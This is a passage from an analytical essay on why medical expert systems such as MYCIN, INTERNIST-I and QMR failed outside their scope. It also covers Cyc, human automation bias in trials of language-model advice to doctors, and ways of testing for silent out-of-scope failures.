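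Pople designed a successor to INTERNIST-I, called CADUCEUS, that was meant to handle time, anatomy and severity. It needed much richer disease profiles, but the medical literature seldom described a disease's course in a usable form. According to Miller, Myers said that he had already put a person-decade of work into the knowledge base and did not have a person-century left to give.

### QMR and the "Greek Oracle"

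In the mid-1980s, Miller and Myers instead kept the existing knowledge base, moved it to a personal computer and changed what the program was for. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) partly blames the field's earlier ambitions for doctors' reluctance to use diagnostic programs. Shortliffe's *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the model they rejected, in which a doctor turned to the program for advice, answered its questions and otherwise deferred to it. This wasted the doctor's skill as an observer and gave the doctor too little control over how to use the program's knowledge.

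INTERNIST-I was also slow, with a consultation usually taking 60 to 90 minutes. Miller's team came to see that most clinicians keep some of their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. The new program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was a set of tools that gave answers within seconds or minutes. A doctor could look up the signs of a disease, find similar diseases, or check how well a suspected diagnosis fitted the patient. When a user entered fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR produced 135 ranked possibilities. An infection of the heart valves came first, and the list also included a leukaemia and complications of rheumatoid arthritis.

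To get from a list of 135 possibilities to a diagnosis, the doctor had to supply the sense of time and anatomy that the program lacked and think of any disease missing from the list. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, called this the "catalyst" model and argued that researchers should evaluate the doctor and program together. QMR was as broad as INTERNIST-I, but it no longer had to be competent across the whole field by itself.

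Before QMR went on sale in the early 1990s, the team demonstrated it to physicians, who expected it to do things it could not do and did not think of some things it could. Miller suspects that sales later faltered because buyers received too little training to correct such mismatches. By 2010 the program was no longer on the market.

### Four commercial programs

*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested QMR and three other internal medicine programs on the same 105 difficult cases involving real patients. Ten expert clinicians wrote the case summaries and listed their own possible diagnoses. The researchers entered the data using each program's own vocabulary and scored the ranked lists of diagnoses it produced.

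The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 percent for the weakest program to 71 percent for the strongest. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts had suggested. However, each program offered about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. Myers had hoped for this kind of help with forgotten diseases in 1970.

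Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the others. The journal's editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), gave the programs a C.

*Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996), a later analysis of the same 105 cases, found that all four programs were significantly more likely to give the correct diagnosis when it was in their knowledge base. Coverage therefore still mattered, even for programs as broad as these. The number of diagnoses a program suggested was unrelated to whether it found the correct one.

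Despite all the attempts at general programs, the diagnostic systems that Miller's 2002 lecture lists as widely used are small, narrow ones that interpret heart tracings, blood gases and lung-function tests. These programs may have succeeded partly because the test limits what they have to deal with. A program that reads heart tracings gets its data directly from a machine, in a standard form, after a doctor has decided that the patient needs a tracing. It can still misread the tracing, but users don't expect it to detect unrelated conditions such as a stomach ulcer.

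### Cyc

INTERNIST-I and its successors were broad only within medicine. They lacked the everyday facts that Lenat thought people use when their expertise runs out. Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply those facts. By 1995, he and his colleagues had spent about a person-century on it and entered roughly a million statements by hand, using some 100,000 concepts. Typical statements are that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

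Even these have exceptions, since a surgeon can see a patient's heart. Cyc therefore stored each statement with the context in which it held, such as ordinary daily life or a business meeting. It treated most statements as true by default and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat's team had first assigned every statement a numerical certainty, somewhat as MYCIN did, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

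Lenat thought people would have to enter the first million or so facts by hand because a program needs background knowledge to understand text. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A program cannot interpret the sentence without knowing something about police and demonstrators, and it cannot learn this by reading unless it can interpret sentences. Lenat thought that statistics about which words occur together would not solve this problem. Once people had entered the initial facts, he thought, Cyc could begin learning from text, perhaps in the mid-1990s.

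Some of the knowledge proved useful. One prototype checked databases for entries that violated common sense, such as an employee hired before they were born. Such a check would have caught the 18-year-old loan applicant with twenty years in the same job. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a commercial system that found a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. But even with this general knowledge, Cyc's staff still had to interview specialists and study documents for each new application.

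Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would make a breakthrough in learning by reading, but it never did. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, calls the project a failure and estimates that it reached about 30 million statements after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and thinks the secrecy of Lenat's company made matters worse. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is more sympathetic and credits Lenat with the first really determined attempt to make AI work by reasoning with explicit statements.

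Cyc's failure does not refute the idea that broad knowledge makes programs less brittle, because Cyc may have needed even more facts, or the conceptual advances that McCarthy thought had to come first. But its results count against Lenat's claim that researchers already understood reasoning well enough and mainly needed to give programs more knowledge. The project also showed that acquiring general knowledge one statement at a time was expensive.

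### General-purpose language models

Language models acquired much of this knowledge by a method Lenat had ruled out. Developers train them to predict words in an enormous amount of text, without first giving them a hand-built store of common sense. Current models easily work out who "they" are in the sentence about the police. Lenat was wrong about the method, but the result supports the broader claim that a program with general knowledge copes better with unexpected questions.

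The older explanations of failure fit language models poorly. A language model composes its answer in words, so it does not have to choose from a fixed list of diseases. A user can tell it that the pain began at the navel and moved, or that a patient's relative died after the same treatment. When asked how to treat cholera, a current model puts replacing lost fluids first. Today's models handle most examples of this kind, so calling them narrow expert systems with better English would be misleading.

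Recent tests in medicine support this, but also show weaknesses. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of diseases that cause blisters in the mouth, compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3, two general models not built for this rare group of diseases. Assessors judged Claude's advice on managing the disease appropriate in every case, and Gemini's in 98 percent. But they rated the diagnostic reasoning as good in only 61 percent of Claude's answers and 40 percent of Gemini's, and most of the rest as middling rather than poor. The benchmark had only four classes, so it tests whether a model can tell these diseases apart better than it tests whether a model can recognise that a patient has something else.

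*Intelligence without intuition*, a 2026 pilot study, asked expert physiotherapists to assess how three models handled low-back pain. The median rating for the models' reasoning at the first stage of diagnosis was "proficient". The experts found weaknesses in logical coherence, empathy and attention to the individual patient. The models departed from expert reasoning most often in intuition, as the Dreyfus brothers might have expected. The study was small, however, and the models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were well behind the best by the end of 2026.

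Long tasks can magnify small differences between models. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the job 82 percent of the time, because 0.99²⁰ is 0.82. At 98 percent per step, the completion rate drops to 67 percent. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

Such uneven ability differs from the narrowness of an expert system. A language model's abilities come from the same training, somewhat as a doctor's do, so good answers about ulcers are evidence that it also knows about heart attacks. In terms of the earlier table of people and programs, learning that a language model can do T should raise the estimated chance that it can do C. The link may be weaker than in people, especially when T is a set of short test questions and C is a week's work.

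There is good reason to think the gap is closing. Programs no longer fail on critics' favourite examples, such as the Frisbee photograph and the 6:25 reservation. Uneven abilities may also do little harm if the weakest ones become good enough for the work. A surgeon who is much better at operating than at writing notes is still safe if the notes are adequate.

However, people give better models harder work, which can expose new weaknesses as fast as the old ones disappear. Tests built from the old examples will miss the new weaknesses.

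## What users assumed and what they could supply

A gap in a program's knowledge does harm only when someone gives the program a case that falls in that gap and then acts on the answer. Many people in the 1980s expected too much of expert systems, but there is much less evidence that they followed bad advice, and few of them ever used one for real decisions.

### Expectations and use in the 1980s

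Bobrow and colleagues' main case of inflated expectations is R1, which DEC almost cancelled three times because it was not the "instant expert" people had wanted. People at DEC expected R1 to do its own job reliably from the start, but nobody there seems to have assumed that a program that could configure a VAX could do other jobs too. When it wasn't reliable, they trusted it less, and the problem reports that plant staff filed in 1980 show that they were checking its output. DEC then had a group sort the complaints by cause and assigned each kind of error to a particular person to fix.

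Doctors had little chance to over-trust MYCIN. Time reported that it never went into regular hospital use, partly because its designers had meant it to replace doctors as diagnosticians, which was unlikely to win doctors over. The Leeds program did reach other hospitals, but Hasman writes that clinicians never used it on a large scale even though it performed well. Hasman argues that clinicians are usually sure of their own diagnosis and see no reason to consult a computer. In a 1990s study of a program that gave treatment advice for fractures, emergency residents were more than 90 percent confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60 percent of those diagnoses were correct. Doctors this overconfident would not have opened a program that could have helped them.

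Developers at the time also worried more about doctors ignoring good advice than about doctors following bad advice. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, criticized designers for measuring a program's accuracy and then treating any reluctance to accept its answers as a problem with the user. One published proposal was to let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. If the ulcer program in the earlier example had worked this way, a doctor could have typed that the man's pain was spreading to his left arm. The program would have accepted the entry without using it and printed the same 85 percent, and the doctor would naturally have assumed that the figure took the arm pain into account.

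None of these accounts describes a patient or customer harmed by an expert system's advice on a case outside its scope. McCarthy's cholera patient was an entry typed in to test MYCIN, and the bicycle with the flat tyre was a joke. In the first Leeds trial, eight real patients had diseases that were not on the program's list, but the clinical team never saw its answers. People mostly foresaw the danger rather than documenting actual harm. The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that the danger was small, because so few doctors used the programs and such a failure would have been hard to trace. If a doctor had followed a program's advice and sent home a man with a heart attack, the hospital would have recorded a missed heart attack, and nobody would have had much reason to look at the program's list of diseases.

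Doctors did widely use programs that read heart tracings, and the evidence of harm from these is better. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Such programs are supposed to detect atrial fibrillation, so these errors were within their scope.

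### Experiments with wrong advice

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave 71 people incorrect advice from an expert system. Thirty-six of them agreed with it every time. They reported less mental effort than the others, remembered less when questioned and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system. This fits the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory from social psychology in which people sometimes weigh an argument and sometimes go by a cue such as who is making it.

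Dijkstra sorted people by what they had done, so some of the difference may lie in the people themselves. Someone bored by the task might have accepted a human adviser's word just as readily. But the earlier *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998) suggests that the computer matters. Its 84 participants judged expert systems to be more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. MYCIN printed its rules so that doctors could decide whether to accept its conclusions, but seeing a rule may have made some readers feel less need to check it.

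Later research on automation bias covers many kinds of machine. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) distinguishes errors of commission, following wrong advice, from errors of omission, failing to act because nothing prompted it. A doctor who trusted the ulcer program could make both errors with one patient, by treating an ulcer the patient did not have and not ordering a heart tracing. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely.

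*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
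|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. All the participants were trained to read mammograms, so they mostly had the knowledge to reject a bad suggestion but didn't use it. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the researchers had made up the AI product and its suggestions.

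People can also agree with a wrong answer without being misled by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. That is still a substantial share, because pathologists had been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they gave up a correct diagnosis in at least three out of ten. Some of Dijkstra's 36 people may likewise have agreed with bad advice because they would have made the same mistake alone.

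### Guessing what else a model can do

To decide which questions to give a program, users need some idea of what it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured how people form that idea. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included mathematics, law, literature and logic puzzles.

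For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so they inferred general competence from one good performance only to a limited extent. The researchers trained a statistical model on the judgements. It predicted, for example, that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect people's confidence in the system's arithmetic, but that a wrong answer in chemistry would often lower their confidence on a question about metabolism. On average, it predicted a 46 percent chance that a wrong answer would change people's minds, compared with 32 percent for a right answer.

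If people treated expert systems in the same way, a doctor who had seen the ulcer program succeed might well have trusted it with the next patient who had stomach pain, though not with a flat tyre. People generalise between cases that look related, so the dangerous out-of-scope cases are those that most resemble the cases a program can handle.

Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can give worse results if its abilities don't match what people expect. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler calculus of one variable. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But suppose users correctly see that the first can do only arithmetic, and assume that the second can do all three subjects. If they give the first model only arithmetic questions, it gets them all right. If they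 give the second equal numbers of questions from each subject, it gets a third of them wrong.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's predicted confidence matched the models' answers. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and a weight, α, sets how much the doubt counts. Each α represents a user who relies on the model only when the chance of a right answer seems to be at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50 percent when α = 1 and 99 percent when α = 99. At 50 percent, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569). At 99 percent, where mistakes count most, people were too confident in GPT-4, the most capable model, and it had the worst score (0.379), slightly below Alpaca, a much smaller model (0.392).

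The difference at the high threshold is small, and it comes from predicted judgements about 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it doesn't show how people use models at work. The models are also old. In one failure, a model calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a line of simple arithmetic wrong, which current models would rarely do. As a model improves at every kind of task, over-generalising from what they have seen does users less harm. Users of expert systems didn't get this benefit, because making a program better at handling ulcers didn't help it with the patient who had a heart attack.

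### Doctors and language models

Recent trials have tested whether doctors notice when a language model gives them wrong advice. In one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who got the unaltered advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group.

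Both groups had sound recommendations for the other three cases, so the doctors with flawed advice probably lost more on the altered cases than these averages suggest. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than they were unaided. Warnings can recover some of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), doctors who saw accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT-5.1's advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone.

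Overall results are better when the errors are the model's own rather than planted. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

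In 48 of these decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. They looked for evidence rather than deferring blindly, but evidence that only seemed relevant was often enough to change their minds. The causation may partly run the other way, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already leaning toward the wrong answer might be more inclined to see support for it.

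Answers about rare diseases are harder to check because few doctors know these diseases well. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who saw a misleading answer about a rare blood disease often made no progress or did worse on their second attempt. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. They tended to rate these answers neutral or negative, so many may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing the right diagnosis. The estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect was.

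Other results favour human oversight. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5 percent of the model's responses. They caught most of these errors, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Many of the invented details were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. A cardiologist can catch an invented detail by checking the patient's record, but if the program never considered a disease, its output contains no claim about that disease to check.

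The largest of these trials, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), involved 9,691 real patients treated by 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities. About half of the officers used a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 percent in the group without it, a difference that was not significant. Reviewers found no sign that the model had caused harm. An experiment in which half of the recommendations contain serious errors is a much harsher test, and is better evidence of how doctors respond to bad answers than of how often they get them.

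### Can the user supply what the program lacks?

McCarthy accepted that users could make up for MYCIN's narrowness. He wrote that the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as the user had common sense and understood its limitations. Nearly every doctor meets the first condition but may not meet the second. A doctor could know that cholera patients need fluids without knowing that MYCIN never considers them, and might take their absence from the recommendation as a sign that this patient doesn't need them.

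*Common Sense Reasoning* records a stricter rule that an audience member proposed at McCarthy's lecture. For the patient to be safe, at least two of the program, the physician and the patient need common sense. If one were ever enough, the questioner said, it would have to be the patient, who could leave. If only the program had common sense, it would go unused in the long run. If the program and the physician both had it, the patient's lack of it might not matter.

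By this rule, a program without common sense is safe only if both the physician and the patient have it. MYCIN can't easily meet that condition, since a patient with meningitis may be a baby or too ill to object. McCarthy replied that with MYCIN, the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. The questioner gave no real argument that a sensible physician isn't enough, and physicians treated babies and unconscious patients long before there were computers. But the program gives physicians a reason to set aside their own judgement, so a sensible physician is enough only if he or she keeps using that judgement.

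The Leeds team offered another version of the defence when they compared their program to a stethoscope, which a doctor is free to disregard. As they pointed out, nobody says that a stethoscope makes a diagnosis. What the doctor hears may confirm an earlier impression or be a reason to look for more evidence. This describes well how to use a fallible program, but with a stethoscope the doctor interprets the sounds, whereas the Leeds program did the interpreting itself and could report only the diseases on its list. A doctor can hear an unexpected heart murmur through a stethoscope, but could not have learned of an unlisted disease from the program's printout.

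By the mid-1980s, some developers had stopped presenting their programs as experts. Beau Sheil of Xerox told Time that more and more programs were acting as "knowledgeable assistants". Time's example was ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that helped cancer specialists plan drug treatment. As the doctor filled in the patient's forms, it recommended doses and checked for a buildup of toxic effects. The Pittsburgh team also stopped presenting its program as an expert when it turned INTERNIST-I into QMR.

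A new label doesn't make wrong advice easier to spot, but some programs did divide the work differently. Bobrow and colleagues describe Pride, which helped Xerox engineers design the parts that move paper through a copier. Its builders called it a designer's assistant because they expected it always to lack some design knowledge. One rule required a roller called the idler to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller that drove it. If a design broke this rule, Pride suggested widening the idler or narrowing the driver. But there might be no roller of that size, or a wider one might rub against another part. When its suggestions didn't lead to an acceptable design, Pride prompted the engineer for guidance. The engineer could fill in for the program because Pride showed that the problem was still unsolved, whereas a program that confidently names the wrong disease gives its user no such signal.

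### How good the user has to be

Whether an adviser and a user do better together depends on how well the user can tell good advice from bad. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked this out with simple probabilities. In their example, a program is right 70 percent of the time and its user, working alone, is right 60 percent of the time. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but is no more likely to accept good advice than bad. When the user rejects advice, considering it has left less time to solve the case, and the user gets only 40 percent of those cases right. Together they are right 55 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55), which is worse than either alone.

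If the user accepts 70 percent of the good advice and 30 percent of the bad, the result rises to 66 percent. That is better than the user does alone but worse than accepting everything. On these figures, the user would have to be right about the advice roughly 78 percent of the time before checking it worked better than accepting all of it. Lehner and colleagues thought users could learn to do this. They cite an experiment in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked dramatically improved people's results. They also noted that developers who want people to use a program are unlikely to advertise its weaknesses.

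The program is always wrong on out-of-scope cases, so a user who accepts all its answers gets none of these cases right. If these cases are no harder than the rest, a user who accepts half gets 20 percent right, compared with 60 percent when working alone. Routine acceptance can therefore be the best policy on average but the worst for patients whose disease is not on the program's list.

A user could avoid this by keeping such cases away from the program, but that can require some of the knowledge the program was supposed to provide, as with the heart attack that looks like an ulcer. Still, it is often easier to see that a case might not fit than to diagnose it. A doctor can notice that the man is sweating more than ulcer patients usually do without recognising the heart attack. A hospital could also replace the judgement with a routine, such as taking a heart tracing from every older patient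 with upper abdominal pain before anyone uses the program. That would work for the dangers someone had thought of in advance.

If the case does reach the program, the user has to decide which of its answers to accept. Woods argued that nobody knew much about how well people do this, or how much expertise they need to recognise a case that is beyond the machine. Users can check an answer by solving the problem independently, but a doctor who does that for every patient saves no time. Woods also argued that users who are responsible for a decision take a risk when they overrule the machine, because they will be blamed if it was right. Some avoid this dilemma by always rejecting the machine's advice and others by always accepting it. Those who always accept it may also lose the skill they need to check it, because they no longer practise.

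This matters most for beginners. Hasman concluded that programs like the one from Leeds might raise inexperienced clinicians to the level of their senior colleagues, so beginners have the most to gain. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists also agree with wrong AI advice more often, and in the mammogram study the least experienced radiologists did worst when the suggestion was wrong. A novice who would be right 40 percent of the time alone does much better by accepting every answer from a program that is right 70 percent of the time. Telling novices to check more carefully could make their overall results worse, unless someone also teaches them which cases to doubt.

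Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have even less to check its answers against. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK and ten medical scenarios. The study first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. Participants had to identify the underlying condition, such as a common cold, anaemia or gallstones, and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or a family doctor (Scimex, *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*). The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used none of these models.

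Language models already had nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but they did not improve the participants' decisions. Bean and colleagues make a stronger claim in their summary, that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement. The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

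All three models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may mislead people less. Incomplete information is harder to fix, because people who don't know which symptoms matter can't be expected to mention them. MYCIN had an advantage here over a chatbot that relies on users to volunteer information. It prompted users for each fact its rules needed, so they could not accidentally leave out an important one if MYCIN had a rule about it.

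## How testing hid the gap and how it can expose it

Buchanan admitted in 1981 that a doctor could seldom find out from an expert system where its abilities ended. The doctor could look at published test results instead, but some of the best-known tests used only cases within the program's scope. Even very good results on such a test did not show how the program would handle other patients.

### Three trials of MYCIN

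The MYCIN group formally tested its program three times. For a 1974 dissertation, Edward Shortliffe asked five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford to judge the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. They approved of just under 75 percent of it, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the group's book that draws on Shortliffe's part of the 1983 handbook *Building Expert Systems*. A second study used 15 patients and ten judges, half of them from outside Stanford, and some judges took more than a year to return their forms. The approval rate was again about 75 percent, which discouraged the group because it had wanted at least 90 percent before offering MYCIN for use on patients.

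In both studies the judges knew that the advice came from a computer, and nobody knew what rating a human specialist would have received. One judge commented that the computer lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The group attributed such remarks to bias about the proper role of computers. Bias may have played that part, but MYCIN had no way of detecting how sick a patient looked.

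Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, fixed both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or meningitis rules picked ten challenging patients with infectious meningitis from old records at a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. The researchers compiled a detailed summary of each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and time in hospital before treatment, and gave MYCIN only that information.

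The same summaries went to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. They could consult any books and had no time limit. Each case had ten prescriptions, including MYCIN's and the treatment the patient had actually received.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then acted as judges. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation before rating the ten prescriptions, which arrived in random order and a standard format. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

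| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases approved by most judges (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, lowest to highest | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

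MYCIN received the highest rating, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The three cases in which it failed to win a majority mostly concerned whether to start with one drug or two. MYCIN missed no treatable organism, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its thoroughness, since a rare disease stays in the program once someone has entered it. The human prescribers missed one seven times, five of them in a case of tuberculous meningitis. None of those misses came from the doctors who had treated the patients, but these doctors had prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

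Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, calculated that two judges would disagree about 4 times in 10 on whether a prescription was acceptable. He also found a way to have the judges rate each other's recommendations. They averaged 70 percent, and half of them scored higher than any of the ten prescribers, including MYCIN. By this measure, the 75 percent that had disappointed the group was a good result, and probably no one could have reached 90 percent.

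The trial showed that MYCIN, given a good written summary of a patient with infectious meningitis, could choose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists. This was a strong result, and few expert systems of the time had been tested nearly as carefully.

### What the meningitis trial left out

All ten patients in the MYCIN trial had infectious meningitis, the disease its meningitis rules were written for. A physician had chosen them from old records. On a ward, a doctor would first have to suspect meningitis, and might be wrong. Bleeding around the brain can also cause headache and a stiff neck, but no patient with that condition could have entered the trial. For a similar reason, INTERNIST-I's makers had to leave 23 of their 42 cases out of its test.

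Yu and colleagues explain that they hand-picked cases instead of using consecutive patients because a run of ordinary meningitis admissions might have contained only a few kinds of case and would not have fully tested either MYCIN or the doctors. This is a good reason if the aim is to compare skill at treating meningitis, but hand-picked cases don't show how often the program would meet a patient it was not meant for.

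Ten consecutive patients would have been too few anyway to reliably include one outside the program's scope. If 3 percent of patients are out of scope, a run of ten will include none of them 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰ = 0.74). It takes 99 patients to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

The trial's main standard of correctness also made some failures hard to see. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives a hypothetical case in which MYCIN recommends treatment for four likely bacteria and the laboratory then grows a fifth, which no expert had expected. The group did not want to call this an error, and counted MYCIN's advice as correct if the experts agreed with it, even when both turned out to be wrong. This standard is fair to MYCIN because nobody could have done better with the same facts, but a fact missing from the summary could lead both MYCIN and the judges to the wrong answer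 without lowering the score. (Yu and colleagues did check separately whether each treatment covered the organism eventually found.) The Leeds trial avoided this problem by using each patient's final diagnosis as the standard.

### The silent failure rate

A short formula shows how much a test on in-scope cases can leave out. Let *q* be the share of a program's cases that are out of scope, *a* its accuracy on the others, and *r* the share of out-of-scope cases that it flags, by refusing to answer or by giving a warning. If the program never abstains on an in-scope case, the share of all cases that end in a silent failure is

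(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) + *q*(1 − *r*)

The first term covers ordinary mistakes on in-scope cases, and the second covers out-of-scope cases that the program answers without a warning. The formula counts all the cases in the second group as wrong, which slightly overstates the danger because a program will sometimes be right by luck.

In a test like the meningitis trial, *q* is zero, so the second term disappears and the result depends only on *a*. The next table gives the silent failure rate for an invented program in three settings. The last two columns show the effect of two possible improvements.

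| Share of cases out of scope | 95% accurate, flags none | 99% accurate, flags none | 95% accurate, flags 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 30.7% | 9.5% |

Suppose stomach specialists use the program on patients whom other doctors have already examined and referred. Only 3 percent are out of scope, and about 8 percent of all patients get a wrong answer without a warning. The hospital then installs the same program in its emergency department, where nobody has examined the patients first and 30 percent are out of scope. There, a third of the patients get a wrong answer without a warning, even though the program is still 95 percent accurate on the cases it was meant for.

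The best way to improve the program also depends on who uses it. In the specialists' clinic, raising its accuracy from 95 to 99 percent prevents more silent failures than making it flag 80 percent of out-of-scope cases. In the emergency department, the extra accuracy hardly helps, because 90 percent of the silent failures are out-of-scope patients. The two improvements are equally useful when a little under 5 percent of cases are out of scope. A team that tests only on in-scope cases will naturally work on accuracy, regardless of the setting.

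The first Leeds trial came close to the 3 percent row. Its program gave 23 of 304 patients (7.6 percent) a wrong answer without a warning, and eight of those 23 had diseases not on its list. Doctors had already screened the trial's patients, and *q* could have been much higher without the screening.

### Seven tests and what they catch

To estimate the silent failure rate, a tester needs one set of cases to measure how common out-of-scope patients are and another to see what the program does with them. The tester also needs to know whether the program is as accurate elsewhere and how people use its answers. Each test in the table can expose a failure that the meningitis trial could have shown only in part or not at all.

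| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Unselected consecutive patients | Out-of-scope patients are more common than the builders assumed |
| Cases just outside the boundary | The program gives a plausible but wrong answer for a patient who resembles its usual ones |
| Cases with two diseases | The advice suits one disease but not the patient |
| Nonsense cases | The program accepts facts that are impossible or do not describe a patient |
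| Cases with the right answer removed | The program picks the best remaining answer when it should reject them all |
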